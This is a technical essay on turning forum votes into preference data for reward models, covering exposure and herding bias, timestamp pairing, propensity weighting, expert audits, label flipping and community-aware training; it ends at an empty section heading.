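A forum download usually gives a curator the text, score and posting time of each answer, but not how many people saw it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset shows what a curator can do with those three facts. Stanford released 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice, and explained most of the filters it used. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has more than a million pairs.

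### Comparing answers within a thread

Each Stanford pair contains two direct replies to the same post. To see what this removes, let $T$ be the number of people who visit a thread and $v$ the share of them who see a given answer, so that its exposure is $Tv$. Then

$$\frac{S_A}{S_B} = \frac{T\,v_A\,a_A}{T\,v_B\,a_B} = \frac{v_A\,a_A}{v_B\,a_B}.$$

Taking the ratio of two scores from the same thread cancels out the thread's popularity, but the effects of posting time and position remain in $v$, and those of herding and reputation remain in $a$. Subtracting the scores does not cancel popularity. If traffic doubles, a 10-point lead becomes a 20-point lead, while the ratio stays the same.

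Curators who collect single answers for a model to imitate can also compare scores within threads. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal and colleagues converted each comment's score to a percentile within its thread. Choosing by percentile gives answers in quiet threads the same chance as answers in busy ones, though a percentile means little in a thread with two answers.

### Timestamp pairing

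The Stanford Human Preferences dataset controls for posting time by keeping a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. Fein and colleagues have since applied this method, called timestamp pairing, to short stories.

Stanford states this rule in two contradictory ways. The introduction gives it as above, but the list of selection criteria requires the preferred comment to be "written no later than" the other one. A field in the data shows that the preferred comment is the later one. It records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and Stanford specifies that this number is never negative. A curator who followed the listed criterion would collect the pairs the method is meant to exclude.

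The method assumes the later answer had less exposure, which is usually but not always true. Suppose 1,000 people visit a thread, 50 of them before the later answer appears. An early vote then puts the later answer on top, where the remaining 950 all see it, and half of them also read the earlier answer below. The later answer has 950 viewers and the earlier one has 525. If 4% of each answer's viewers upvote it, the later answer scores 38 and the earlier one 21, so the pair passes the filter even though the answers are equally good.

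Timestamp pairing also deletes labels without correcting any. Suppose that answer B from the opening example, with a score of 30, was posted after answer A, with a score of 50. Timestamp pairing drops the pair, which removes a wrong label but also the evidence that B's readers liked it twice as much. It drops correct labels too. An excellent first answer that outscores every later one never appears as a winner in the training data, because the first answer in a thread can appear only as a loser and the last only as a winner.

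Herding remains, because an early upvote can attract more votes to an answer whether the answer was posted early or late. Stanford warns that visible scores influence voters, so its labels may differ from those that independent votes would produce, and models trained on them may not work well where people vote without seeing scores. Stanford also warns that the preferred comment may not be the more factual one. That warning applies to every correction in this section, because none of them adds information about what is true.

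The short-story experiment also raised the concern that a reward model could learn to recognise marks of lateness. No study has tested this directly on forum answers, but the size of the effect follows from how the curator selects the pairs. For two answers with text $x$,

$$\frac{P(A \text{ labelled better} \mid x)}{P(B \text{ labelled better} \mid x)} = \frac{P(A \text{ later} \mid x)}{P(B \text{ later} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(A \text{ scores higher} \mid A \text{ later}, x)}{P(B \text{ scores higher} \mid B \text{ later}, x)}.$$

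The curator wants the reward model to learn only the final fraction. The fraction before it is the odds that A came later, judging by the text. Clues could include the phrase "to add to the answer above" or a mention of newer software. If such clues put the odds at 60:40, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will add $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$ to A's reward.

Search engines have had a similar problem when learning from clicks. If someone skips a result and clicks one further down, developers can reasonably infer that the person prefers the lower one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that this method finds only preferences that contradict the order shown, and that ranking systems trained on them tend to reverse that order unless developers add further rules. Timestamp pairing likewise finds only preferences that contradict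 the order of posting.

A curator can check for the problem by training a small model on pairs from before the filter to predict, from the text alone, which of two answers came later. If the model does no better than chance, the problem is probably small. If it predicts well, the curator can divide the weight of each remaining pair by the estimated probability that its winner came later, which cancels the unwanted fraction. A pair whose winner had an 80% chance of having come later would count 1.25 times, and one with a 40% chance would count 2.5 times. This remedy is derived from the formula, not from an experiment.

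### Matching on time instead

Alternatively, a curator can pair answers posted at nearly the same time, whichever scored higher. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* for DialogRPT, a set of Microsoft models that predict which Reddit replies will attract more votes and responses. They paired replies only if both responded to the same comment, appeared within an hour of each other and differed in score by more than a set threshold.

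The DialogRPT model trained on votes picked the higher-scoring reply in 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 53.1% for a baseline that used only length. The researchers also showed judges 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies without any votes. Reddit users' feedback was a useful but incomplete guide to the judges' preferences. The models trained on votes and reply counts matched 62.9% of those preferences, and adding a model that recognised human-sounding replies raised this to 79.2%.

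Time matching keeps pairs that the earlier answer won, so the later answer is no longer guaranteed to be the winner. Exposure can still be unequal, because a busy Reddit thread can get a large share of its readers within an hour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that social influence and unequal visibility may remain in their pairs. On Stack Exchange, where the median wait for a first answer was 2.8 hours, a one-hour window would leave few pairs. Basing the window on the thread's traffic would make more sense than using a fixed number of minutes.

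### Minimum scores

Minimum scores remove answers that hardly anyone has judged. Stanford's dataset includes only posts with at least 10 points and comments with at least 2. Scores start at 1, so a comment needs at least one upvote, whereas Fein and colleagues required 10 for a story.

A minimum reduces the risk of mistaking a lack of votes for disapproval, but it doesn't make exposure equal, and it narrows what the reward model can learn. If both answers in every pair have some support, the model trains on good answers paired with better ones and never on an answer that readers rejected. Gao and colleagues allowed a reply with more downvotes than upvotes to be the loser of a pair but not the winner. This rule is sensible for other datasets too, because a negative score, unlike a zero, shows that people saw the answer and disliked it.

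### How wide should the gap be?

Curators disagree about whether to drop pairs with similar scores. Stanford suggests considering only pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score. Fein and colleagues drop pairs where the gap is less than 25% of the winner's score. But Wang and colleagues trained separate models on Stack Exchange pairs with different gaps and concluded that the gap made no significant difference. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model got right.

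| Gap in points | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The averages are close, but scores for the narrowest gaps were about five points lower than for the widest on RewardBench and four points higher on RM-Bench.

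The evidence for requiring wide vote gaps is weaker than the advice implies. The Stanford team trained a model on r/askculinary pairs with a vote ratio of at least 2, and it beat a model trained on all the pairs when the test pairs had ratios below 3.5. But the team also limited the selected data to five pairs per post, so either change could explain the improvement. Fein and colleagues used a minimum gap in every version of their training data, so they never tested its effect. Both teams also measured success by how well their models predicted votes, while Wang and colleagues used outside benchmarks.

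The teams also measured different things. Stanford and LitBench use proportions, while Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by points, which depend on traffic. If readers vote independently and rarely downvote, chance typically changes the gap by about $\sqrt{S_A+S_B}$, so a better measure of how clear a win is would be

$$z = \frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{S_A + S_B}}.$$

| Scores | Gap | Ratio | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
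| 3 and 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 and 189 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 50 and 30 | 20 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 200 and 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

The Stack Exchange experiment grouped pairs by point difference, so a win by 200 to 189 falls in the group with the largest differences, even though it is less convincing than a win by 3 to 1. The experiment is a good reason not to filter by point difference, but it doesn't show that close contests are as informative as clear ones.

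A strict margin also discards many pairs, because most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than 10 upvotes. A curator with millions of pairs can probably skip the margin and let the random errors average out, but with only a few thousand, each wrong label matters more and filtering by $z$ is reasonable. A margin reduces only random error, whatever the size of the dataset. Answers A and B pass easily at 50 to 30 even though the label is wrong, and in the urn model a margin makes the problem worse.

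### Limiting the pairs from each thread

A thread with $m$ answers can produce $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Stanford collected up to 50 comments per post, which allows 1,225 pairs, so one busy thread could count as much as 1,225 threads with two answers each. The errors in those pairs can also be correlated. If a lucky early vote put one comment at the top of a 50-comment thread, that comment could undeservedly win 49 pairs.

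Stanford suggests limiting the number of pairs per post when training, and used a limit of five in its own r/askculinary test. It also recommends fewer passes through the data, because a model that sees the same comment in many pairs can memorise it. Wang and colleagues used a stricter limit, drawing only two answers from each thread. A limit stops a few threads from dominating the data but doesn't correct for exposure or herding within each thread.

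### Balancing length

To balance their story pairs, Fein and colleagues compared pairs with similar differences in length. Suppose the winner is about 100 words longer in 600 pairs and about 100 words shorter in 400. After 200 of the 600 are removed, preferring the longer story no longer helps a reward model predict the winner. Longer stories had won 65% of the pairs, so balancing must have removed at least 30% of the data.

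Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, describe ways to keep more of the data. They predicted votes, prizes and editors' decisions for 2.8 million texts, and looked for features that predicted success without reflecting quality. They deleted some of these features from the text, such as signatures and web links. For others, they trained separate models on texts with similar values of the feature, or estimated how much the feature contributed to each prediction and subtracted that amount. On r/WritingPrompts votes, removing the influence of 70 such features lowered the model's AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.74, so roughly a sixth of its advantage over guessing had come from them.

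Spangher and colleagues also point out that these adjustments change what the model predicts. After an adjustment for length, it predicts which of two equally long texts people prefer. If readers upvote long answers because they explain more, the adjustment removes some of the real quality signal along with the bias. Balancing should come last, because timestamp pairing, margins and any change to the labels can affect how often the longer answer wins.

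### Dividing votes by exposure

The filters described so far choose which labels to keep, and none of them can turn a wrong label into a right one. Propensity weighting can. It divides each vote by the estimated chance that a visitor saw the answer at the time:

$$\hat S = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where $s_k$ is $+1$ for an upvote and $-1$ for a downvote, and $p_k$ is the chance of being seen when someone cast vote $k$. If $N$ people visit and the chance stays at $p$, the expected score is $Npa$. Dividing by $p$ gives $Na$, the score the answer would have received if everyone had seen it.

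Suppose 1,000 people visited the thread containing A and B. Everyone saw A, and 300 saw B, so the corrected scores are

$$\hat S_A = \frac{50}{1} = 50, \qquad \hat S_B = \frac{30}{0.3} = 100.$$

These correspond to approval rates of 0.05 and 0.10, and the label flips to B.

Joachims and colleagues used this method to train search engines on clicks. In their simulations, a system trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained on weighted clicks approached the performance of a system trained on complete, unbiased judgements. With little data, the system trained on raw clicks did better. A vote with a $p$ of 0.1 counts as ten votes, so a few unusual votes can distort a small sample.

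### Estimating who saw what

Forums rarely publish views per answer, so a curator has to estimate them. The most reliable method is to move answers around at random, but only the platform can do this. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with one chosen at random from the first 21. By comparing the same results in different positions, they estimated how much attention each position received. The least visible position got about 12% as much as the top.

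Stack Exchange has been running something similar since 2009, when it began listing tied answers in random order. Let $R$ be the attention the upper of two tied answers gets relative to the lower one, and let $Q$ be the older answer's approval relative to the newer one's. The odds that the next vote for either goes to the older answer are $QR$ when it is on top and $Q/R$ when it is below. Dividing one by the other removes $Q$ and leaves $R^2$. In threads with 15 answers, the older answer's share was about 45% on top and 25% below, so

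$$R = \sqrt{\frac{0.45/0.55}{0.25/0.75}} \approx 1.6.$$

The upper answer therefore gets about 1.6 times as much attention as the one below it. This estimate is rough because the two shares come from different periods, and it covers only neighbouring places. Extending it down the page compounds any error. Five places down, an $R$ of 1.6 implies a difference of about 10 times, while an $R$ of 1.4 implies about 5 times.

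Another option is to fit a curve to all the positions. Joachims and colleagues used

$$p_r = \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{\eta}$$

in their simulations, where $r$ is the place on the page and a larger $\eta$ means attention falls faster. With $\eta = 1$, a vote in tenth place counts ten times as much as one in first place. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used weights based on real search clicks that rose only to 2.51 in tenth place. It used these fixed weights after an automatic method gave poor estimates, possibly because the clicks contained other biases.

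The choice of curve can change which answer is labeled better. Suppose the answer in first place has 40 votes and the one in tenth has 12. The steep curve raises the 12 votes to 120, so the tenth-place answer wins. The search-based weights raise them only to 30, so it loses. Neither curve comes from forum data, and a curator can't get one from average votes at each place alone, because better answers tend to rise to the top. To separate attention from quality, the curator still needs ties or some other random ordering.

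An answer's position on the page also changes over time. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) presents a method for recommendation systems that estimates an item's chance of being seen at each moment. A curator could do something similar with Stack Exchange's public data, which records the day and order of votes. Burghardt and colleagues used these records to work out the order of answers just before each vote. This isn't possible with a dataset that contains only final scores, like Stanford's.

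### When the estimate is wrong

Errors in these estimates can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose answer C scores 60 from 1,000 viewers and answer D scores 15 from 300. C is slightly better, with an approval rate of 6% against D's 5%. If the curator thinks only 200 people saw D, D's estimated rate rises to 7.5% and the label wrongly favors D.

Joachims and colleagues found that underestimating a low chance of being seen can be harmful, while overestimating it is tolerable. They recommend clipping, which replaces any estimate below a chosen limit with that limit. With a limit of 0.3, D's estimated exposure returns to 300 and C ranks first again. However, clipping gives the least visible answers less correction than they need.

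A cautious curator could also change a label only when the new label would hold despite a large error in the estimated viewer ratio. B beats A if A had more than 1.67 times as many viewers. The actual ratio is 3.33, so the new label holds for errors of up to a factor of two. For C and D, the mistaken estimate of 5 is only slightly above the 4 needed to flip the label, so dropping the pair is safer.

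Propensity weighting doesn't remove herding, but the model of position bias described earlier can correct for some of it. Burghardt and colleagues built a ranking method, RAICR, that uses the model to infer which of two answers is better. With the values used in their simulations, an answer in first place gets

$$0.045 + 0.91\,(0.2 + 0.8q)$$

of the votes, where $q$ is the share of judgements based on content that favour it. For two equally good answers, this comes to 59%. An answer on top that gets only 57% of the votes is therefore probably the worse one.

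In the simulations, RAICR did at least as well as ranking by popularity or by the most recent choice, even when the simulated voters didn't follow the model. Its estimate of position bias came from the group that saw the popularity label, so the estimate includes some herding. A curator would need new estimates for real forum threads.

### Answers with very few votes

An answer that one of ten viewers upvotes has the same approval rate as B, but on much weaker evidence. Statisticians have two standard ways to allow for this. The Wilson lower bound is the bottom of a confidence interval for the true approval rate. If a share $\hat a$ of $n$ viewers upvoted the answer, the bound is

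$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is now a constant, 1.96 for a 95% interval. Shrinkage instead pulls every rate towards the forum's average $a_0$, as though $m$ typical viewers had already seen each answer:

$$\frac{\text{upvotes} + m\,a_0}{n + m}.$$

The table uses an average of 3% and an $m$ of 100.

| Answer | Upvotes and viewers | Raw rate | Wilson lower bound | After shrinkage |
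|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| B | 30 of 300 | 10.0% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| E | 1 of 10 | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

B still beats A, and E falls to last place. Ranking E last is sensible when choosing an answer for a model to imitate, because E's quality is uncertain, but it is risky when making preference pairs. E may be as good as B, but either method would label it worse than A because so few people saw it, which brings back the bias that propensity weighting was meant to remove. It is safer to leave out pairs when it is too uncertain which answer is better.

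Both methods need the number of viewers or an estimate of it. Without either, a curator can apply them to upvotes as a share of all votes. This works with Stack Exchange's data, which records upvotes and downvotes separately, but not with Stanford's dataset, which gives only a net score for each comment. The share measures whether voters agreed with one another, rather than how many readers liked the answer enough to vote.

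### Looking for cleaner votes

Some votes need less correction because readers cast them under better conditions. Burghardt and colleagues, who studied paid workers and Stack Exchange, propose that forums initially hide scores, show each reader the answers in a different random order, and add up the votes across all positions. This gave fairly consistent results in their experiment, where the two oldest answers had similar popularity whether workers saw only those two or eight answers, with a rank correlation of 0.58 when scores were hidden.

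A curator can't change how a forum works but can look for threads where its design distorted votes less. On subreddits that hide new scores, the best time to record them is just after they become visible, before they can influence voters, though a comment's position on the page may still have affected its votes.

When two Stack Overflow answers have equal scores and appear in random order, neither herding nor position favours one over the other on average. Whichever answer receives the next upvote could then be used as the preferred answer in a pair. Each vote is only one reader's opinion, but errors unrelated to the text would average out over the millions of votes that Burghardt and colleagues analysed.

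The author's reputation and the answer's length could still affect those votes, but a curator could restrict the pairs to authors with similar reputations and then balance the lengths. Ties are most likely when scores are low, so the pairs would provide little information about the most popular answers. Even a few thousand pairs would make a useful test set for comparing reward models trained on raw scores, timestamp pairs and propensity-weighted votes.

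## When are new judgements or separate community labels needed?

Propensity weighting can't repair a label when readers who saw all the answers on equal terms would still prefer the wrong one.

Suppose 8% of viewers upvote an answer with insecure code, 5% upvote a secure one, and nobody downvotes either. If 100 people see each answer, the secure one finishes ahead by luck about one time in six. If 1,000 people see each, that happens only about 0.3% of the time, so collecting more votes makes the wrong label more likely.

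Every correction for exposure or herding is meant to recover $a$, the net approval per viewer. Let $q$ be the quality the curator cares about. If $a_A > a_B$ but $q_A < q_B$, a perfect correction always labels the pair wrongly. Telling voters about the security flaw might change $a$, but voters would keep some preferences even if they were fully informed. A programmer with a deadline may upvote code they know is unsafe, and voters may upvote a joke even though they can see it doesn't answer the question.

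*Beyond Exchangeability* (2016) presents a model that filters self-reinforcing votes out of Stack Exchange and Amazon data to estimate each response's "intrinsic quality". The researchers checked the estimates against the tone of users' comments on each response. This check can show that the model recovers what readers like, but not that the responses they like are good, because the comments come from the same communities as the votes.

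### Auditing a sample

To find out whether the voters or the voting conditions are at fault, a curator can show a few hundred randomly chosen pairs of answers to two panels, one of ordinary readers and one of experts. Both panels see the answers in random order, without scores, dates or authors' names. The ordinary readers choose the answer they prefer, as players did in the image game, and the experts choose the one that is more accurate or safer.

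If the readers disagree with the votes, the scores have probably been distorted by exposure, herding or reputation, and reweighting may help. If the readers agree with the votes but the experts don't, the curator needs different labels.

Several people should judge each pair, so that the curator can tell a wrong label from a matter of taste. Glenski and colleagues measured agreement among their players with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. If experts have a kappa near 0 on some type of question, their majority choice isn't a reliable standard either.

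Experts are expensive, and those in the Reddit study needed 15 to 30 minutes per question. At that rate, 400 pairs would take one expert 100 to 200 hours. If that expert agreed with the votes on 70% of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. An audit can therefore check a few broad subjects, but not every subreddit.

The results can also calibrate the votes that nobody audited. A simple model of the audited pairs is

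$$p = P(\text{experts prefer the higher-scored answer}) = \sigma(\alpha_k + \beta z),$$

where $\alpha_k$ depends on the subject $k$ and $z$ measures how clear the win was, as in the previous section. The curator then replaces each remaining label, which treats the winner as certainly better, with the estimated probability $p$. The training loss for a pair becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

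where $\Delta$ is the reward of the higher-scored answer minus that of the lower-scored one. This loss is smallest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If experts agree with the votes 80% of the time, the ideal gap is about 1.4. If they agree only half the time, it is 0.

Calibration can stop a reward model from learning that popular security code is good, but it can't teach the model which code is secure. That requires labels from the experts or from a program that checks for known flaws.

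### Flipping labels that punish refusals

When voters consistently reward the wrong thing, a curator may be able to correct many labels without judging each pair separately. Movva and colleagues tried this on votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Using a method that finds features of the answers and describes them in plain language, they found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in the dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had often complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

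The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, starting with those where the feature was strongest, and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

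The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The method also depends on how well the feature identifies wrong labels. The feature covers refusals in general, and only its largest values correspond to proper refusals. A curator who kept flipping labels further down the list could start rewarding refusals of harmless requests.

Forum answers rarely contain refusals, so a forum curator would have to target something else, such as overconfident medical advice. The method should work if a feature of the text reliably distinguishes the bad answers. It would be less useful for insecure code, where the flaw may be a single setting that a description of the whole answer leaves out.

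Someone also has to decide which preferences are wrong. Few people would defend votes for help with violence, but adults disagree about whether a chatbot should write sexual roleplay. LMArena's visitors also favoured such roleplay, and answers that avoided it lost 14 points. Flipping those labels would replace the visitors' judgement with the developer's.

A feature's description can also mislead a curator. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The description alone could suggest that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, although 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A curator who flipped those labels would train a model to bring up the environment when nobody had asked about it.

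The choice affects how people compare chatbots as well as how developers train them. When the researchers flipped the same kind of label in LMArena's rankings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its Elo scale. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that decides which votes to flip may therefore have a commercial interest in the choice, which is a good reason to publish the features, the number of labels changed and some examples.

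Some preferences don't need to be decided centrally. Movva and colleagues let a model learn whether each annotator preferred paragraphs or lists, while keeping everything else the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per annotator, the model predicted their other choices up to 1.1% better. The gain is small, but adapting to format preferences carries little risk, whereas a model that adapts to each person's politics could tell people only what they already believe.

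### Keeping communities apart

A developer can also tell the model whose preference each label records. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) did this by putting the subreddit's name before each question. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, using timestamp pairing and a minimum score ratio of 2. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with the subreddit names, first by imitation and then with DPO, and compared it with a model trained without the names.

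GPT-4 judged which model's answer would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit. The table gives the percentages for those results and for how accurately separate reward models predicted real votes.

| Subject | Reward model, no name | Reward model, with name | Wins against the model without names | Wins with a random name against the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
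| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

Community names improved the reward models by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. One reason may be that a question often reveals where someone posted it. Kumar and colleagues found that the names helped the language model more when a classifier had trouble guessing the subreddit from the question.

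The names had a larger effect on the answers themselves. People who knew eight of the subreddits, or had browsed them for a few minutes, preferred the community-aware model in 46.5% of comparisons and the other model in 37.1%, with the rest tied. On r/Conservative, they preferred the community-aware model by 50.6% to 27.6%. Their preferences were mixed on the history boards, where GPT-4 had found the greatest improvement. Agreement among the judges was modest (kappa = 0.36).

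Adding community names to imitation training brought no clear benefit. Training evidently required examples of what each community had rejected as well as what it liked, so a curator who plans only imitation training has little reason to expect much from adding names.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, tried to learn why communities differ. They chose 19 attributes, nine of them matters of style and manners, such as humour and politeness, and ten of them broad values, such as tradition and achievement. The method has three steps:

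1. A large language model rewrites comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning the same.
2. For each attribute, a small model learns from these rewrites to recognise which version has more of it.
3. A preference model learns from Reddit votes how much weight to give each attribute in each context. During training, the researchers gradually withdraw the small models' output, so the finished model can work without them.

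They tested it on 45 subreddits from 2022 and then on comments from January 2023.

| Model | Accuracy, 2022 | Accuracy, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on the votes | 57.9% | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope, which adds information about time | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

The attributes added 1.2 points to the accuracy of ValueScope, less than half of what information about time had added to the ordinary model. A model given a comment's posting time can partly predict its exposure, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model captures a community's taste better. Communities probably don't change their values fast enough to explain the fall of more than 15 points on the later comments, so some of the original accuracy must have come from something less durable, such as the topics of the year.

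PrefPalette's weights are easy to interpret, but they may also be easy to overinterpret. The model gave great weight to long, detailed replies on r/AskHistorians and to sarcasm on r/MaliciousCompliance, which fits the purpose of each community. But the correlation between detail and preference on r/AskHistorians was only 0.12, so the model can give a large weight to an attribute that doesn't explain most of the votes.

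### Local standards or a common one?

The case for local standards is strongest for style. The advice boards in *VASTU*, for example, rewarded a supportive tone that the science boards penalised. Kumar and colleagues also argue that community labels can help people whose views a general model tends to underrepresent, and their results on r/Conservative and r/AskWomen support this.

Facts such as a drug's safe dose don't vary between subreddits, but a model that learns what each community upvotes may tell a group that distrusts vaccines what its members want to hear. Kumar and colleagues warn about such echo chambers, and Li and colleagues warn that upvotes may show what is locally popular rather than what is desirable. Separate labels also fail to protect minorities within a community. Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so ComPO has to treat each subreddit as though its members all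 agreed.

A developer could use both standards, with a local reward $r_c(x,y)$ for community $c$ and a common measure $t(x,y)$ of truth and safety. Adding them together is risky, because enough popularity can outweigh a falsehood. Suppose a false answer has a local reward of 3 and a common score of −1, and a true one has 1 and 0.5. The false answer wins by 2 to 1.5. It is safer to set a minimum $\tau$ and choose

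$$\arg\max_y\; r_c(x,y) \quad\text{among answers with}\quad t(x,y) \ge \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0$, the false answer is out, whatever its local reward. Moderation on r/AskHistorians already works much like this.

Votes can train $r_c$, but $t$ has to come from experts, code tests or other checks. Someone also has to set $t$ for questions where the communities disagree about the facts.

### Ranking by agreement across groups

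X's Community Notes deals with such disputes by looking for notes, or proposed corrections, that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, built when X was still Twitter. The model predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is the user's leniency, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note on a single scale. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system ranks notes by the remaining term, $i_n$, which is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoints.

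Nobody labels the users or notes as left or right. The program finds all the values together by minimising

$$E + 0.15\,I + 0.03\,V,$$

where $E$ adds up the squared prediction errors over the observed ratings, $I$ adds up the squares of $\mu$ and of the leniency and helpfulness terms, and $V$ adds up the squares of the viewpoints. The penalty on $I$ is five times as heavy as the penalty on $V$, so the program explains as much as it can by viewpoint before it credits a note with helpfulness. A note appears publicly if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

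Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp, with $f_u = 1$, and 20% to the other, with $f_u = -1$. Note P pleases 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, while note Q pleases 65% of each. P wins a simple count, 74% to 65%. If we ignore the penalties, the model fits P's ratings with a baseline of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.4, and Q's with a baseline of 0.65 and a viewpoint of 0. Q ranks higher because its baseline is higher, however large the majority camp is.

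Wojcik and colleagues then audited the results by surveying 7,387 Twitter users who weren't contributors about 38 notes in December 2021. People who saw a note chosen by the factor model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. For notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the reduction was 22%. Democrats found the factor model's notes about 3 points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

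The 41% is probably too high, because the team used that survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly luck. A new survey in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, though it also included some notes that scored too low for public display. A correction chosen using an audit likewise needs to be tested on fresh pairs.

Applying this approach to forum data requires knowing who cast each vote, which forum downloads don't normally include. It also requires many votes from the same people. Wojcik and colleagues could use only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. A platform could run the model on its own records, but an outside curator would have to recruit a panel.

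A single scale may also be too simple. *On the Complexity of Opinions and Online Discussions* (2018) analysed about 4.5 million votes on comments from Yahoo's news and sports services and found that some discussions needed two or three dimensions of opinion. Discussions with more dimensions had less agreement, but the share of upvotes didn't show this. On Birdwatch, though, a second dimension only lowered the prediction error on unseen ratings from 0.076 to 0.073.

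Cross-group ranking removes partisanship from a label but doesn't correct mistakes that the camps share. For example, programmers on the left and right can upvote the same insecure code, and the model would then rate it as broadly helpful.

The system also needs a rule for whose ratings to count. The original version dropped raters who had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, and its filters together removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, Twitter made permission to write notes depend on a contributor's record of agreeing with outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this encouraged conformity. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between viewpoint and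 ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts.

The cause is uncertain because Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. But long-standing contributors shifted more than those who joined after the rule, which is some evidence that the rule mattered.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting users by consistency instead. Their method subtracts the model's prediction from each rating and gives more weight to users whose remaining errors vary less. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep their influence, and the method predicted unseen ratings better than the platform's method did. But consistent users aren't necessarily accurate. An account that always votes for its own side is very predictable, so the method could give it too much weight.

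### Asking voters two questions

LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, lets members vote separately on whether they approve of a comment and whether they agree with it. Only approval affects the comment's place on the page and its author's points. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a post supporting this system, argues that many members upvote only comments they agree with. With a single vote, this gives arguments for what people already believe a strong advantage, although a rigorous case for an unpopular position may be more valuable.

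This gives a curator something that a single score can't, because a comment with high approval and low agreement is probably a good argument for an unpopular view. A curator could also include the difference in agreement, $\Delta g$, when training a reward model on approval:

$$P(A \text{ has the higher approval score}) = \sigma(\Delta r + \delta\,\Delta g).$$

The model would use $\delta\,\Delta g$ only during training, much as Movva and colleagues held length fixed. But people also agree with claims because the claims are true, so this adjustment could remove some evidence of accuracy along with the bias towards consensus.

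A separate vote on agreement works only if voters make two separate judgements. When LessWrong tried the system, some members complained that it took more effort, and others said they wanted agreement to affect the ranking. Both votes also come from the people who happened to see the comment, so exposure and herding can distort each one.

### Learning from what people write

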